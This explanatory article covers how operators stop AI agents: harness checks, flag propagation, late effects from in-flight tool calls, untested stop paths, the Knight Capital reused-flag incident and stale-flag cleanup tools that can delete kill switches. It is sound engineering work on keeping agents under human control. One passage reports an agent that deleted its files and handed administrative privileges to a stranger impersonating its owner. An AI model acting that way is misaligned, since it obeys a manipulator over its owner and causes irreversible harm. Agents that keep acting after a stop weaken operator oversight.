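# Testing the kill switches of AI agents, and why untested ones stop working

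## How AI agents are switched off, and why an unused switch can break unnoticed

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools through which it can act. The model itself only writes text, which can include tool calls. A tool call is a request for one action, such as looking up a record or sending a message. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the software that runs the loop, called the harness. It passes the task to the model, identifies the tool calls in the model's output, carries them out, returns the results, and repeats this until the task is finished. The harness also determines "when execution may stop" (*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, 2026), so most attempts to stop an agent go through it.

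Companies that run agents usually keep a kill switch, a control that lets an operator stop an agent, or one of its capabilities, without deploying new code. The switch is often a feature flag, a named setting that the program reads while running to decide whether to use a piece of code. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, sorts flags partly by how long they should be kept. A flag that hides an unfinished feature should generally be removed within a week or two, but many systems keep a small number of "Kill Switches" almost indefinitely so that operators can turn off non-vital functions under heavy load. A stale flag is one left in the code after its purpose has ended. On a settings page, a kill switch and a stale flag can look identical, because both are old settings that nobody has changed for a year.

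An imaginary online shop has a customer-service agent that reads complaints, looks up orders, issues refunds through a payment company and sends email. Forty copies run at once, one per conversation. For complicated cases, the agent starts a helper agent to collect delivery records. Large refunds go into a queue that a separate job pays out overnight. One afternoon the agent begins refunding customers for parcels they did receive. The shop has a flag called `refund_agent_enabled`, and turning it off is supposed to stop the refunds.

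### One shutdown, link by link

Before anything technical happens, someone has to decide to stop the agent. That decision can be hard even when the stop button is obvious. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an escalator near Boston that trapped a man in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The shop's on-call engineer faces a less clear situation than those riders did, because a burst of refunds could be caused by a fault or by a bad week at the courier.

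The engineer also needs permission, which means an account that can change the flag and the authority to use it without waiting for a manager. Permission can also be too loose. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's.

The next step is to make the change, which may take more than one click. The "kill switch" in the identity company Okta's product for AI agents requires an administrator to disable three things manually: the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server. Okta promises that the agent can get no new access tokens, but only if all three are disabled. An administrator who disables only two may not have stopped the agent at all.

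The new setting has to reach forty running copies. Propagation time is the time from using the switch until every running agent acts on it. Suppose each copy rereads the setting once a minute, at staggered moments, and issues a refund every two minutes. The average copy runs for 30 seconds after the change, so the shop pays out about ten more refunds before the last copy reads the new setting. TechTarget recommends pushing the change to agents as a message, because waiting for them to poll is slower. It also suggests that an agent should switch to a locked or limited mode if it loses its connection to the control.

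Once the setting arrives, the harness must also read it at the right moments. A harness that checks the setting only at the start of a conversation will let a long conversation run to its end. Joshi compares checking once per step, which adds little overhead but can let a tool start after the stop, with checking before every tool start and every new request to the model, which prevents this. The harness must also check the setting before acting on an approval. Otherwise, if a supervisor has a box on screen asking whether to allow a refund and clicks "Allow" five minutes after the stop, the harness will pay it.

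Some tool calls will have started but not finished when the stop comes. A stop can most easily look more complete than it is when there are such in-flight actions. Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in one mode of a desktop harness. The harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and completed its change in all three runs. A change to the outside world that happens after the operator has heard that the agent stopped is a late effect. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found late effects after cancellations and timeouts in widely used agent frameworks.

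When an agent keeps working after a stop request, the cause is mostly design. *Airlock* (2026) tabulates the stop controls in common frameworks and finds that stopping work already under way is mostly cooperative, meaning that the running code has to detect the stop request and act on it. Only killing the process forces the work to stop. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, for example, a cancellation does not stop synchronous tools, which hold up the program until they finish. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, the recipient of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

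Queued jobs and helpers can also carry on after a stop. The shop's overnight payment job is not an agent, so its developers may never have made it check `refund_agent_enabled`. If so, it will still pay every wrongly approved refund at 2 a.m. According to *Airlock*, when an operator cancels an orchestration (a joint run of several agents) in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, the agents that have already received messages continue.

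Last, someone withdraws the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use the payment service and the mail server. This step is important because, as Perez points out, a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it, and revoking a credential works whatever the model writes. TechTarget argues for keeping the kill switch outside the harness so that the agent cannot bypass it. Another reason to keep it outside is that a flag only the harness reads is useless when the harness breaks. But the agent may keep its access for a while after its credentials are withdrawn. At Okta, tokens it already holds stay valid until they expire unless an administrator explicitly revokes them.

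One broken link can defeat the whole stop. As a rough illustration, if each of these eight links works 98% of the time and they fail independently, the full chain works about 85% of the time (0.98 to the eighth power). But some links can fail together, and some can compensate for another's failure. A failure of the company's login system would break the permission, flag and credential-withdrawal links at once. Revoking the payment key stops new refunds even from a copy of the agent that never reads the flag, but that copy could still send email unless someone also revokes the mail credential.

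Looking for a better single place to stop an agent does not help either. Perez lists six places where someone could halt a running agent: the model, the connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the hardware under them, and the power supply. Other software may still carry out the model's earlier instructions after the model is stopped, and the agent's program may start again elsewhere after its server is shut down. Halting the agent at any of the six places also cannot recall an email it has already sent.

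### Manual switches and circuit breakers

Unlike the kill switches described so far, which a person must operate, a circuit breaker trips automatically. *Circuit Breaker* (2014) describes a small piece of code that wraps a risky call and counts its failures. When the count reaches a threshold, five in the sample code, the breaker rejects all further calls without attempting them. The shop could put a breaker on its refund tool that trips after thirty refunds in ten minutes.

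Kill switches and circuit breakers overlap. Hodgson describes a long-lived kill switch as a manually managed circuit breaker, and *Circuit Breaker* recommends that operations staff be able to trip or reset a breaker by hand. Some companies combine automatic detection with manual shutdown. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI has an AI monitor that alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. Nothing triggers Okta's switch automatically, and Okta tells customers who want a near-real-time response to set up alerts and maintain a written manual procedure.

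A breaker acts without waiting for a human decision, but its trigger can be wrong, so that needs testing too. A breaker set to trip at thirty refunds in ten minutes won't stop an agent that wrongly issues twenty in that time. A breaker on an unreliable service probably trips now and then in normal operation, so its operators learn whether it works. Operators don't learn this about a manual switch on a well-behaved agent, because they have no reason to use it outside a test.

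### Why the fault stays hidden

The shop's refund code runs thousands of times a day, so if an engineer breaks it, customers complain within an hour. The code that stops refunds may run only once a year, so an engineer who breaks it will hear nothing. The settings page will still display the flag and its current value, even if changing the flag no longer stops refunds.

Engineers who look after ships and power plants call this a hidden failure, meaning a fault in a standby control that shows only when someone tests or needs the control. The 2017 International Maritime Organization definition quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Hidden Failure* covers failures that are not immediately evident to operations or maintenance staff, and lists protective functions, standby equipment and backup power supplies as typical places for them. According to another definition in the same entry, specific tests, such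 as periodic ones, may reveal the fault.

Software engineers reached the same view from their own outages. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* warns that "the code path you never use is the code path that (often) doesn't work". It adds that operators have little experience with the quirks of a mode they rarely use, which raises the risk further. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* reports that bugs in emergency code can stay hidden for months or years until an unlikely set of coincidences triggers them.

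A stop routine that nobody has edited can still break, because it depends on other code, a settings service, accounts and people, all of which keep changing. People trust old switches too much because the routine's own instructions are the same ones that passed their tests when it shipped.

AWS prefers to avoid standby code by running the emergency path in production all the time. A company cannot fully apply this approach to its agent, because the agent would always be stopped, but using the switch regularly might work. Google suggests regularly running a small subset of servers near overload to exercise the code for that condition, and the shop could similarly stop one of the forty copies of its agent every day.

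### Five ways a switch decays

An unused switch probably breaks most often because the code around it changes. For example, if the shop's engineers move email into a new service and don't add the flag check to it, the switch will still stop refunds, but customers will keep receiving emails that promise them. Joshi found a real case of this kind of drift, though not in a kill switch. The same harness could run in more than one mode, and a comparison of two modes found 32 recorded baselines and six test files failing for one of them. Nobody had noticed because the default tests passed.

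A switch can also break when someone repurposes its flag. A repurposed flag is an old feature flag given a new meaning in a system that may still contain code using the old meaning. Suppose `agent_pause` once halted the shop's agent, and a team now uses it to send large refunds to a human. If half the servers still run the old code, turning the flag on halts the agent on those servers and only reroutes large refunds on the rest. In 2012, a reused flag at the trading firm Knight Capital started abandoned code.

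A switch can also fail in a situation where nobody has tried it. The shop's team has only ever stopped the agent in the middle of a chat. When the operator stops it halfway through a refund split across two cards, the harness treats the half-finished payment as a crash and restarts the agent to complete the job. AWS describes an outage from around 2001 that followed this pattern. Amazon's web servers fetched shipping speeds from a local cache and fell back to the main database if the cache failed. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every web server queried the database at once, and the load took down the whole website and stopped fulfilment centres worldwide. In 2025, the internet company Cloudflare set off an outage by using a kill switch on a type of rule it had never tried the switch on.

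Access and contact details go out of date even when nobody changes the software. Of the two people at the shop who could change the flag, one has left and the other's login expired after ninety days without use. The emergency number rings in an office that the company closed in spring. Automatic renewal can fail too. Surfing Complexity's *The dangers of SSL certificates* discusses an outage at the software project Bazel, where a website certificate expired even though a system existed to renew it. Adding new subdomains had broken the renewal, and the system sent no notifications of the failures.

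Finally, staff forget the procedure. The shop's on-call engineer is supposed to turn off the flag, cancel the overnight queue and revoke the payment key, but they joined in June and have never seen it done. They turn off the flag, see refunds fall and go back to bed without doing the other two steps. AWS notes that by the time a rare bug surfaces, the engineers who wrote the code have probably forgotten how it worked too, which makes the bug harder to fix.

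### Exercises that use the switch

Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* compares an untested recovery mechanism to a ladder that someone climbs for the first time during a fire in a tall building. Three kinds of exercise give people practice before an emergency. A shutdown drill is a planned exercise in which people use the kill switch and measure the result. A game day is a scheduled exercise in which a team responds to a staged failure with its real tools, repeated often enough to build what AWS's *Game day* calls "muscle memory". In a chaos experiment, engineers introduce a fault of limited scope to test a stated prediction about a system. For example, the shop might predict that one copy of its agent will issue no refunds after its first minute cut off from the settings service, then cut it off to check.

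Automated tests take less work than any of these and can catch much of the decay in code, but they are weak at catching problems on the human side. A nightly script can turn off `refund_agent_enabled` in a copy of the system and confirm that refunds stop. But the script logs in with its own account, so it would pass even if the on-call engineer's account had expired.

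## Knight Capital in 2012: a reused flag that started abandoned code

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about ten percent of all trading in US-listed shares. For about 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs bought and sold shares that neither Knight nor its customers wanted, and Knight lost over $460 million. The program was running code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. Developers had reused that code's feature flag for something new, so the flag started the old code on the one server that still had it.

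The most detailed public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. The order describes how Knight broke a rule on trading controls. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. Because the SEC wrote the order to establish violations, it gives exact dates and lists missing procedures but has little on why Knight's engineers acted as they did.

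### How the old code lost its stopping point

The program was an order router called SMARS. Other parts of Knight's system passed it "parent" orders, such as a customer's request to buy 1,000 shares. The router filled a parent order by sending one or more "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues, depending on how many shares were available. If each child order was for 100 shares, the router had to stop once ten of them had gone through, because an eleventh would buy shares that no customer had asked for.

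Power Peg was an old function inside the router that sent child orders. While Knight used it, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order, and Power Peg stopped when the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the live servers, where its flag could still start it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the router's sequence of steps so that another application could use it. After that, Power Peg could still send child orders but would no longer stop when the parent order was full, and Knight did not retest it.

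The failure stayed hidden for seven years. Power Peg never ran in that time, so no customer complained and no trade went wrong. The broken part was itself a stop control, though an automatic one that no operator touched. The engineers who moved the counter were working on a different application and had no everyday reason to think about a function that Knight had stopped using two years before.

The New York Stock Exchange planned to open its new Retail Liquidity Program on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once turned Power Peg on. Knight meant to delete Power Peg in the same release, so that setting the flag to "yes" could start only the new code.

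That plan depended on the release reaching every server. Knight installed it on a few servers at a time from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. On the missed server, a flag set to "yes" would still start Power Peg.

Installing a release in stages usually lets engineers spot trouble on a few servers before the rest are affected, but it probably couldn't here, because orders carrying the flag only began to arrive on 1 August. Until then, the eighth server behaved like the other seven.

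### The morning of 1 August

The first warnings came before the market opened. From about 8:01, an internal system responded to orders meant for pre-market trading under the new scheme with automatic emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 it had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight staff. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening either. A person who did open one might easily have taken "disabled" to mean that an old function was safely off.

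When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid succession regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders had been filled, but did not send this information to the router.

The old code turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. It averaged about 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all the trades and the price moved by more than ten percent.

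At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The head of the New York Stock Exchange said that the exchange had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening, according to Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders, and its unwanted positions eventually came to more than 3,000 times that amount. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when volume was high. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell which program was causing the problem.

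Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Customer orders kept arriving with the flag set, and they now started the old Power Peg code on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

The engineers had reversed the code change but not the change in the flag's meaning. The SEC writes of "orders sent with the repurposed flag", which suggests that the flag was part of each order. If so, Knight may have had no single setting to turn off. It would have had to stop setting the flag on new orders or stop the orders from reaching the router.

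According to an analysis cited by Silver-Greenberg and colleagues, trading volume on the exchange that morning was 12 percent above its recent average in the first minute, 116 percent above it by the third, and about six times normal at its peak at 9:58. It was close to normal by 10:15. The SEC's order omits the time of the failed fix, so it is unclear whether the fix caused that peak. The order also omits how Knight finally stopped the trading.

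Knight first put its loss at $440 million, more than its $289 million in revenue for the previous quarter (The New York Times, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, 2012). Its shares lost about three quarters of their value in two days. Eleven months later, its parent company merged with the trading firm GETCO.

### No kill switch failed at Knight

Short accounts tend to focus on the technician's mistake. Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman, in *Preventing Crashes*, write that a "small error" nearly bankrupted Knight when it accidentally reused discontinued code. The error was small, but it could do this much damage only because Knight had kept Power Peg, broken its counter, reused its flag and set no limit on the orders its router sent out.

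The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting this router when the router itself misbehaved, so the order doesn't support using Knight as an example of a kill switch that failed because nobody had tested it. The SEC also found that Knight's technology staff lacked the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. According to a footnote in the order, one trading group at Knight had an automatic shutdown that stopped certain strategies from trading when they passed a profit-and-loss limit. The company therefore seems to have known how to build such a control, but it had not put one on the router.

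Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that employees, market overseers and rival firms all asked where the "off" switch was. David Lauer, who had traded at a high-speed firm until the year before, said that even a minute or two of delay would have surprised him. Another expert said that every firm where he had worked had an automatic kill switch as a last resort.

Knight's competitors may not have been as well protected as these comments suggest. *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, drew on interviews with people at more than 30 trading firms, brokers, exchanges and other market businesses. Two-thirds of the firms that traded with their own money had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm, and so had every exchange. One firm had two because, as at Knight, a repair made things worse. Someone fixing the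 error behind the first introduced the bug that caused the second.

If someone had cut off Knight's router at 9:35, soon after the exchange got in touch, the firm would have lost about $51 million instead of $460 million, assuming the loss built up evenly over the 45 minutes. The loss would probably have been even smaller, because trading volume was climbing for most of the first half hour. But $51 million is still a large loss for five minutes, which shows why a manual switch is not enough for a system this fast. The Chicago Fed lists a kill switch as one of several controls that might have contained the loss, along with limits on how many orders a firm can send in a given period, how large a position it can take in a day and how much it can lose.

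Some trading firms already had kill switches, but the Knight case led regulators and exchanges to consider using them more widely. SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology* reports that industry panelists at an SEC meeting in October 2012 all supported kill switches but could not agree on how to build them. SEC chairman Mary Schapiro asked whether a "blunter but simpler" tool would be better than one that adapted to conditions. The panelists agreed that simplicity mattered, but they wanted several layers and thresholds so that the switch would not go off at the wrong time. *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares* (Flanagan, 2012) reports that by December, exchanges on both sides of the Atlantic were starting to introduce such systems.

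The Knight case is useful to someone who maintains a kill switch mainly because of how Power Peg broke. A developer moved a function that it relied on, and an agent's stop routine can break in the same way. Unlike Power Peg, which did harm because it started, a broken stop routine does harm by letting the agent carry on.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident like the one on 1 August. Its order describes no rehearsal of stopping the router, although Knight did practise disaster recovery. A shutdown drill could have revealed that the router had no kill switch as soon as someone asked the technology team to take it off the market and time how long that took.

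### Which checks could have caught the fault

The SEC names three measures, any one of which could have revealed the fault or prevented the losses. The earliest was a retest of Power Peg in 2005, after Knight moved the counter. In the SEC's view, a written rule requiring that retest could have revealed that the counter no longer worked. But a test that only checked whether Power Peg sent child orders would have missed the fault. To find it, the tester would have had to let a parent order fill completely and then check that Power Peg sent no more child orders.

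The second measure was a double-check of the installation in July 2012, which the SEC believed could have identified the missed server and prevented the incident. This was probably the easiest of the three, because it only required comparing the software on eight machines. It would have left the broken counter on any server that still had Power Peg, but nothing would have started that code.

The third was to feed the "Power Peg disabled" emails into Knight's monitoring. The SEC thought this could also have prevented the losses, but it is the least certain of the three because staff would have had less than 90 minutes to see the alert, work out what an abandoned function had to do with the new release, and fix or disconnect the right server. A team that had rehearsed taking a server out of service could have acted without fully understanding the message.

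Other controls would have limited the damage. The SEC notes that Knight had no adequate check on the router's output, such as comparing the orders leaving it with the orders entering it. On 1 August that comparison would have shown millions of orders going out for 212 coming in, so even a very loose threshold would have caught the fault. Knight also had no limit on the firm's total exposure that would automatically block new orders. Either control would have worked as a circuit breaker, even if nobody knew that Power Peg existed. Knight's reviews of its controls had not considered that this router might malfunction.

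In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), the engineer John Allspaw argues against reading the order as an explanation of the accident. Saying what people could have done, he writes, does not explain why their actions made sense to them at the time. He points out that any outage has missed warning signs, and that many engineers glance at alerts every day and take them for normal noise. He also asks whether it is surprising that a team would respond to trouble after a release by going back to the last working version.

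Allspaw lists questions the order leaves open. Why was the technician confident that all eight servers had the new code? Had emails like these gone out before, and did the recipients trust them? Why did the team think removing the new code might help? The answers would matter to anyone designing a drill. For example, if the installation tool had reported success on all eight servers, a second technician reading that report would have missed the fault too.

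One reader, JC, replied below the post that hindsight had little to do with it. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, required checks on orders just before they reached the market. The reply is fair about the missing controls on the router's output, because the rule already covered erroneous and duplicate orders. Allspaw answered that the rule left the details to each firm by using words like "appropriate". His side gets some support from the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, which says that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule and that the Knight case was its first enforcement action under it.

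JC's reply is much weaker for the 2005 retest, which came five years before the rule. The case for limits on what a system can send out is strong, because a company that relies on people to catch every such slip will eventually miss one. The claim that one retest or one double-check would have saved Knight is plausible but unproven.

Hindsight also affects how people judge a decision to stop. Allspaw (2019) compares Knight with the New York Stock Exchange, which halted trading for several hours in July 2015 after finding a fault in its systems. Critics blamed Knight for not stopping, then blamed the exchange for stopping. Staff who have seen both reactions have good reason to hesitate before using a kill switch, even one that works.

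### The same mistake with an AI agent

Companies can now use feature flags to decide which tools an agent may use. In AI Engineer's *Agents Need Feature Flags* (2026), the backend engineer Sachin Gupta recommends a kill switch for the whole agent and one for each tool. In one example, an operator revokes an agent's email permission during a conversation, and the agent offers to draft the message instead. An agent with many tools will have many flags, and developers will be tempted to reuse old names.

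Suppose the online shop once let its agent hand out goodwill vouchers. When the flag `agent_vouchers` was on, the harness sent a £10 voucher after each complaint until the customer's running total reached £30. The shop ended the scheme but kept the code. A developer later moved the running total into the refund tool, and nobody tested the voucher code afterwards.

Two years later, the team wants the agent to look up customers' voucher balances. Someone finds an unused flag with a fitting name, `agent_vouchers`, and makes it the permission for the new lookup tool. The agent's 40 copies run on ten workers, server processes that host four copies each. The new harness code reaches nine workers, and the tenth keeps the old version. When the team turns the flag on, 36 copies get the lookup tool. The other four start sending a £10 voucher after every complaint, with no upper limit.

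An hour after a release, the on-call engineer sees a stream of vouchers and rolls the release back. Now all ten workers have the old code, the flag is still on, and all forty copies send vouchers. Turning the flag off first would have stopped new vouchers on every worker that rereads it. But the shop reused the flag's name, and its current notes describe `agent_vouchers` as permission to read a balance. That description is wrong for the worker causing the trouble, and it gives the engineer no obvious reason to connect the flag with money going out.

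If the team had created a new flag called `voucher_balance_lookup`, the tenth worker would have ignored it, because the old code never reads a setting with that name. Missing that worker would still have caused a mild fault, leaving four copies of the agent unable to look up a balance. Using a new name takes almost no effort, and it protects the shop even when someone forgets to update a server.

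In the AI Engineer talk, Gupta advises checking a tool's flag just before the tool runs. This is good advice, but it would not have helped on the tenth worker. The old code could correctly read the flag as "on" before every voucher and still do the wrong thing, because "on" meant something different in that code.

The shop can guard against this by having each worker report its software version and turning on the flag only after all ten report the new one. The check must also count the responses, since a forgotten worker may not respond at all. The service that issues vouchers could also enforce a daily limit on their total value, which would apply to every worker, including one running forgotten code.

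## Finding stale flags and removing them without losing the kill switches

Knight Capital's abandoned Power Peg code could start in 2012 only because Knight had left both the code and its flag in place. Deleting stale flags together with their code prevents this kind of accident. But an unused kill switch looks much like a stale flag, so engineers can delete it by mistake during a cleanup.

### Why old flags stay in the code

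A developer can add a flag in minutes. To remove one, someone has to find all the code that reads it, decide which behaviour to keep, and delete the other behaviour and its tests. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) puts this work at one to two hours per flag at the delivery company DoorDash. In May 2026 DoorDash had over 56,000 flags, of which 1,659 were stale by its own rule. Clearing that backlog by hand would take roughly 1,700 to 3,300 hours, and its developers create about 2,300 new flags a month.

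Often nobody feels responsible for removing stale flags. *Introducing Piranha* (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, 2020) reports that at Uber a flag's author may have changed teams or left, and that developers don't always prioritise cleanup. The leftover code slows developers down even if it never runs, because they have to read around it, maintain its tests and wait longer for builds. A fault in the flag system can also turn the code back on.

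Flags also multiply the states a program can be in. With n independent on/off flags there are 2^n combinations, which is 8 for three flags and 1,024 for ten. If a test suite takes five minutes, running it in all 1,024 states takes about three and a half days. Hodgson argues that teams don't need to do this because most flags don't affect each other. They usually only need to test the settings about to go live, the same settings with the newly released features off, and perhaps every flag on.

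That is reasonable for ordinary features, but a kill switch has to work whatever the other flags are set to. If a flag switches the online shop between an old and a new refund form, turning off `refund_agent_enabled` has to stop refunds through both. Each stale flag near the payment code doubles the number of flag combinations in which the kill switch has to work.

### Flag counts in Kubernetes and GitLab

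Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, measured how flags accumulate in two large open-source projects: Kubernetes, which manages programs that run across many servers, and GitLab, a platform for software developers. Both projects define their flags in known files, so Tërnava could count flags added and removed by using a script to find new and deleted definitions in the files' recorded changes.

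| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered, to August 2025 | 8 years 7 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Flags active at the end | 155 | 403 |
| Median lifespan | 734 days | 185 days |
| Active flags older than any flag yet removed | 8 | 25 |

Kubernetes and GitLab both remove most of their flags, but more slowly than they add them. The median lifespans include flags that are still active, using a statistical method that accounts for their unknown removal dates. Kubernetes flags last about four times as long as GitLab flags, but Kubernetes releases quarterly and GitLab monthly, and a typical flag in either project lasts about six releases. A company setting an age limit for its flags should therefore probably count releases instead of days.

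The Kubernetes totals may overstate how many flags its developers have removed. The developers reformatted or re-sorted the file of flag definitions three times, and the script counted each rewritten line as one flag removed and another added. If the totals include all of these edits, about 210 of the 603 additions were not new flags, and Kubernetes has removed about 60% of its flags, not 74%. The number of active flags would not change.

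Some of GitLab's 25 very old flags may be there on purpose, and this limitation of the figures matters more for kill switches. Tërnava treats the flags in both projects as temporary, but counted the flags in all eight of GitLab's folders, including one for operational flags, which GitLab lets developers keep indefinitely. At least one of the 25, though, is a development flag that had been active for more than 1,845 days.

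The study also covered only two open-source projects, which are weak evidence about private companies, and all the flags it examined were simple on/off switches. We can't tell from GitLab's current published list of 698 flags whether its total has grown since the study, because the list includes flags for the paid edition, some of which GitLab defines in a separate directory that Tërnava does not appear to have counted.

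*An Extended Model of Software Configuration* (Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Fatima and Williams, 2022) summarises a study of 12 Python projects whose developers removed 75% of flags within 49 weeks, though some of the remaining flags were not meant to last that long. It also cites a survey in which practitioners knew that removing old flags was important but used clean-up practices less than any other kind of practice.

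### Which flags should stay

How long a flag should last depends on its purpose. Hodgson distinguishes four kinds. Release flags hide unfinished features, and ops (operational) flags include kill switches. Experiment flags compare two versions of something for a few hours or weeks. Permissioning flags, which might give paying customers extra features, can last for years.

GitLab sets time limits for similar categories of flags. Flags that reduce deployment risk may stay for two months, flags that hide unfinished work may stay for four, and flags for beta features or experiments may stay for six. Operational flags have no limit, but their owners must decide every 12 months whether they still need them. Each operational flag must also have a runbook, a set of written instructions that describes when to use the flag.

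Flag labels differ between products, which can mislead a team that moves from one to another. Unleash's *Feature Flag Types* gives an "operational" flag an expected lifetime of seven days and lists "kill switch" as a separate, permanent type. GitLab's developers would label a kill switch "operational", but in Unleash a kill switch with that label would pass its expected lifetime after a week.

Many cleanup tools rely on how long a flag has stayed the same. Uber's default example is eight weeks without a change, according to Barik and colleagues. DoorDash uses 90 days, but only for flags that the code still refers to and that nobody has archived or put on an exclusion list. CloudBees' *flag status*, which describes a commercial flag-management product, defines a flag as stale if programs read it during the past seven days and always got the same value. A working kill switch meets that definition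 as long as the agent behaves well.

An operator can mark a flag as permanent to prevent this, but the label can hide a fault. CloudBees' *Understanding flag impressions and activity status* says the product stops tracking readings of permanent flags, so "stale or inactive behavior goes undetected". If a developer accidentally deletes the code that reads a kill switch, the product won't show that the readings have stopped, which would have been the easiest warning to notice. A team that uses the label needs its own check that the agent still reads the flag.

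### How a removal tool can delete a kill switch

Piranha, the tool that Barik and colleagues built at Uber, needs the flag's name, the value to keep, and the flag's owner. It parses the source code into a tree of its grammatical parts and replaces each read of the flag with the fixed value. Then it simplifies the result. If a condition is now always true, Piranha keeps the code for "true" and deletes the alternative. A second pass follows variables and helper functions that carry the flag's value elsewhere. Piranha also deletes any test labelled for the discarded value.

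Every week an automated process runs Piranha on Uber's list of stale flags and sends each proposed deletion to the flag's author. The author can accept it, edit it, or reject it and mark the flag as still in use. Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues report that over 18 months Piranha proposed changes for 1,381 flags, and developers accepted 65% of them without edits.

Suppose the shop's harness contains this code, and `refund_agent_enabled` has been on for two years:

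```
if flag_is_on("refund_agent_enabled"):
    issue_refund(order)
else:
    stop_agent()
```

If a tool of this kind treats the flag as stale and keeps the value "on", one line remains:

```
issue_refund(order)
```

The tool worked correctly, but the agent no longer has an off switch. The mistake happened earlier, when a rule based on age put the flag on the list. The shop's tests still pass because the tool also deleted the one that turned the flag off and checked that refunds stopped. Only a reviewer can prevent the deletion, and that reviewer may have inherited the flag and see its removal as routine cleanup.

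Barik and colleagues note that a flag may still serve as a kill switch after its feature has reached every user, although they say most flags at Uber do not end up this way.

The settings page may not show the loss either. According to GitLab's *Use ChatOps to enable and disable feature flags*, a flag's record stays in the database after developers remove the flag from the code.

DoorDash's newer system uses AI agents for the same work. One agent looks up the flag's live value, which can differ from the default in the code, and an engineer confirms which value to keep. Other agents then edit the code, run the tests and submit the change for review. In a trial on 50 flags, engineers accepted 31 removals unchanged and 14 after minor revisions. They had to make significant corrections to the other five, in which the agent had missed one or two links in a long chain of function calls. Chandratre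 and Datar observed no bugs from the changes. The average removal took under 14 minutes and cost $4.79.

These results show that the system is good at removing a flag once someone has decided it should go, but not how well DoorDash makes that decision. If an engineer correctly confirms that a kill switch is "on", the system removes it. Chandratre and Datar suggest that a future version could skip this confirmation for low-risk cases, such as an on/off flag that is on for everyone and defaults to on in the code. An unused kill switch can fit that description, so the exclusion list would have to include every kill switch.

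The script in GitLab's *delete_old_feature_flags.rb* selects flags that are more than 12 monthly releases old, but only from two folders meant for temporary flags, so it won't select an operational flag that a developer has filed correctly. GitLab's *AI Feature flag removal* describes a tool that uses the AI model Claude to make the edits. That tool starts from all flag definitions above the same age, so a company using this approach needs a separate rule to protect its kill switches.

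### Sorting the shop's ten flags

The shop's team begins by listing every flag it can find in the settings service and in the code, since a flag can remain in one after someone has deleted it from the other. For each flag, the team records its owner, its purpose, when someone last changed it and when a program last read it.

| Flag | What it controls | Owner | Value and last change | Last read | Decision |
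|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `refund_agent_enabled` | The whole agent | On-call team | On, 26 months ago | Today | Keep |
| `refund_tool_enabled` | Refunds only | Left the company | On, 14 months ago | Today | Keep, find an owner |
| `email_tool_enabled` | Emails only | On-call team | On, 19 months ago | 4 months ago | Keep and repair |
| `helper_agents_enabled` | Starting helper agents | Agent team | On, 12 months ago | Today | Keep |
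| `agent_pause` | Human review of large refunds (once halted the agent) | Payments team | On, 5 months ago | Today | Replace under a new name |
| `new_refund_form` | Old or new refund form | Web team | On, 11 months ago | Today | Remove |
| `courier_lookup_v2` | Old or new source of delivery records | Agent team | On, 8 months ago | Today | Remove |
| `apology_wording_test` | Comparison of two apologies | Nobody | On for half, 7 months ago | Today | Choose one, then remove |
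| `old_payment_gateway` | Refunds through the previous payment company | Payments team | Off, 24 months ago | Today | Remove |
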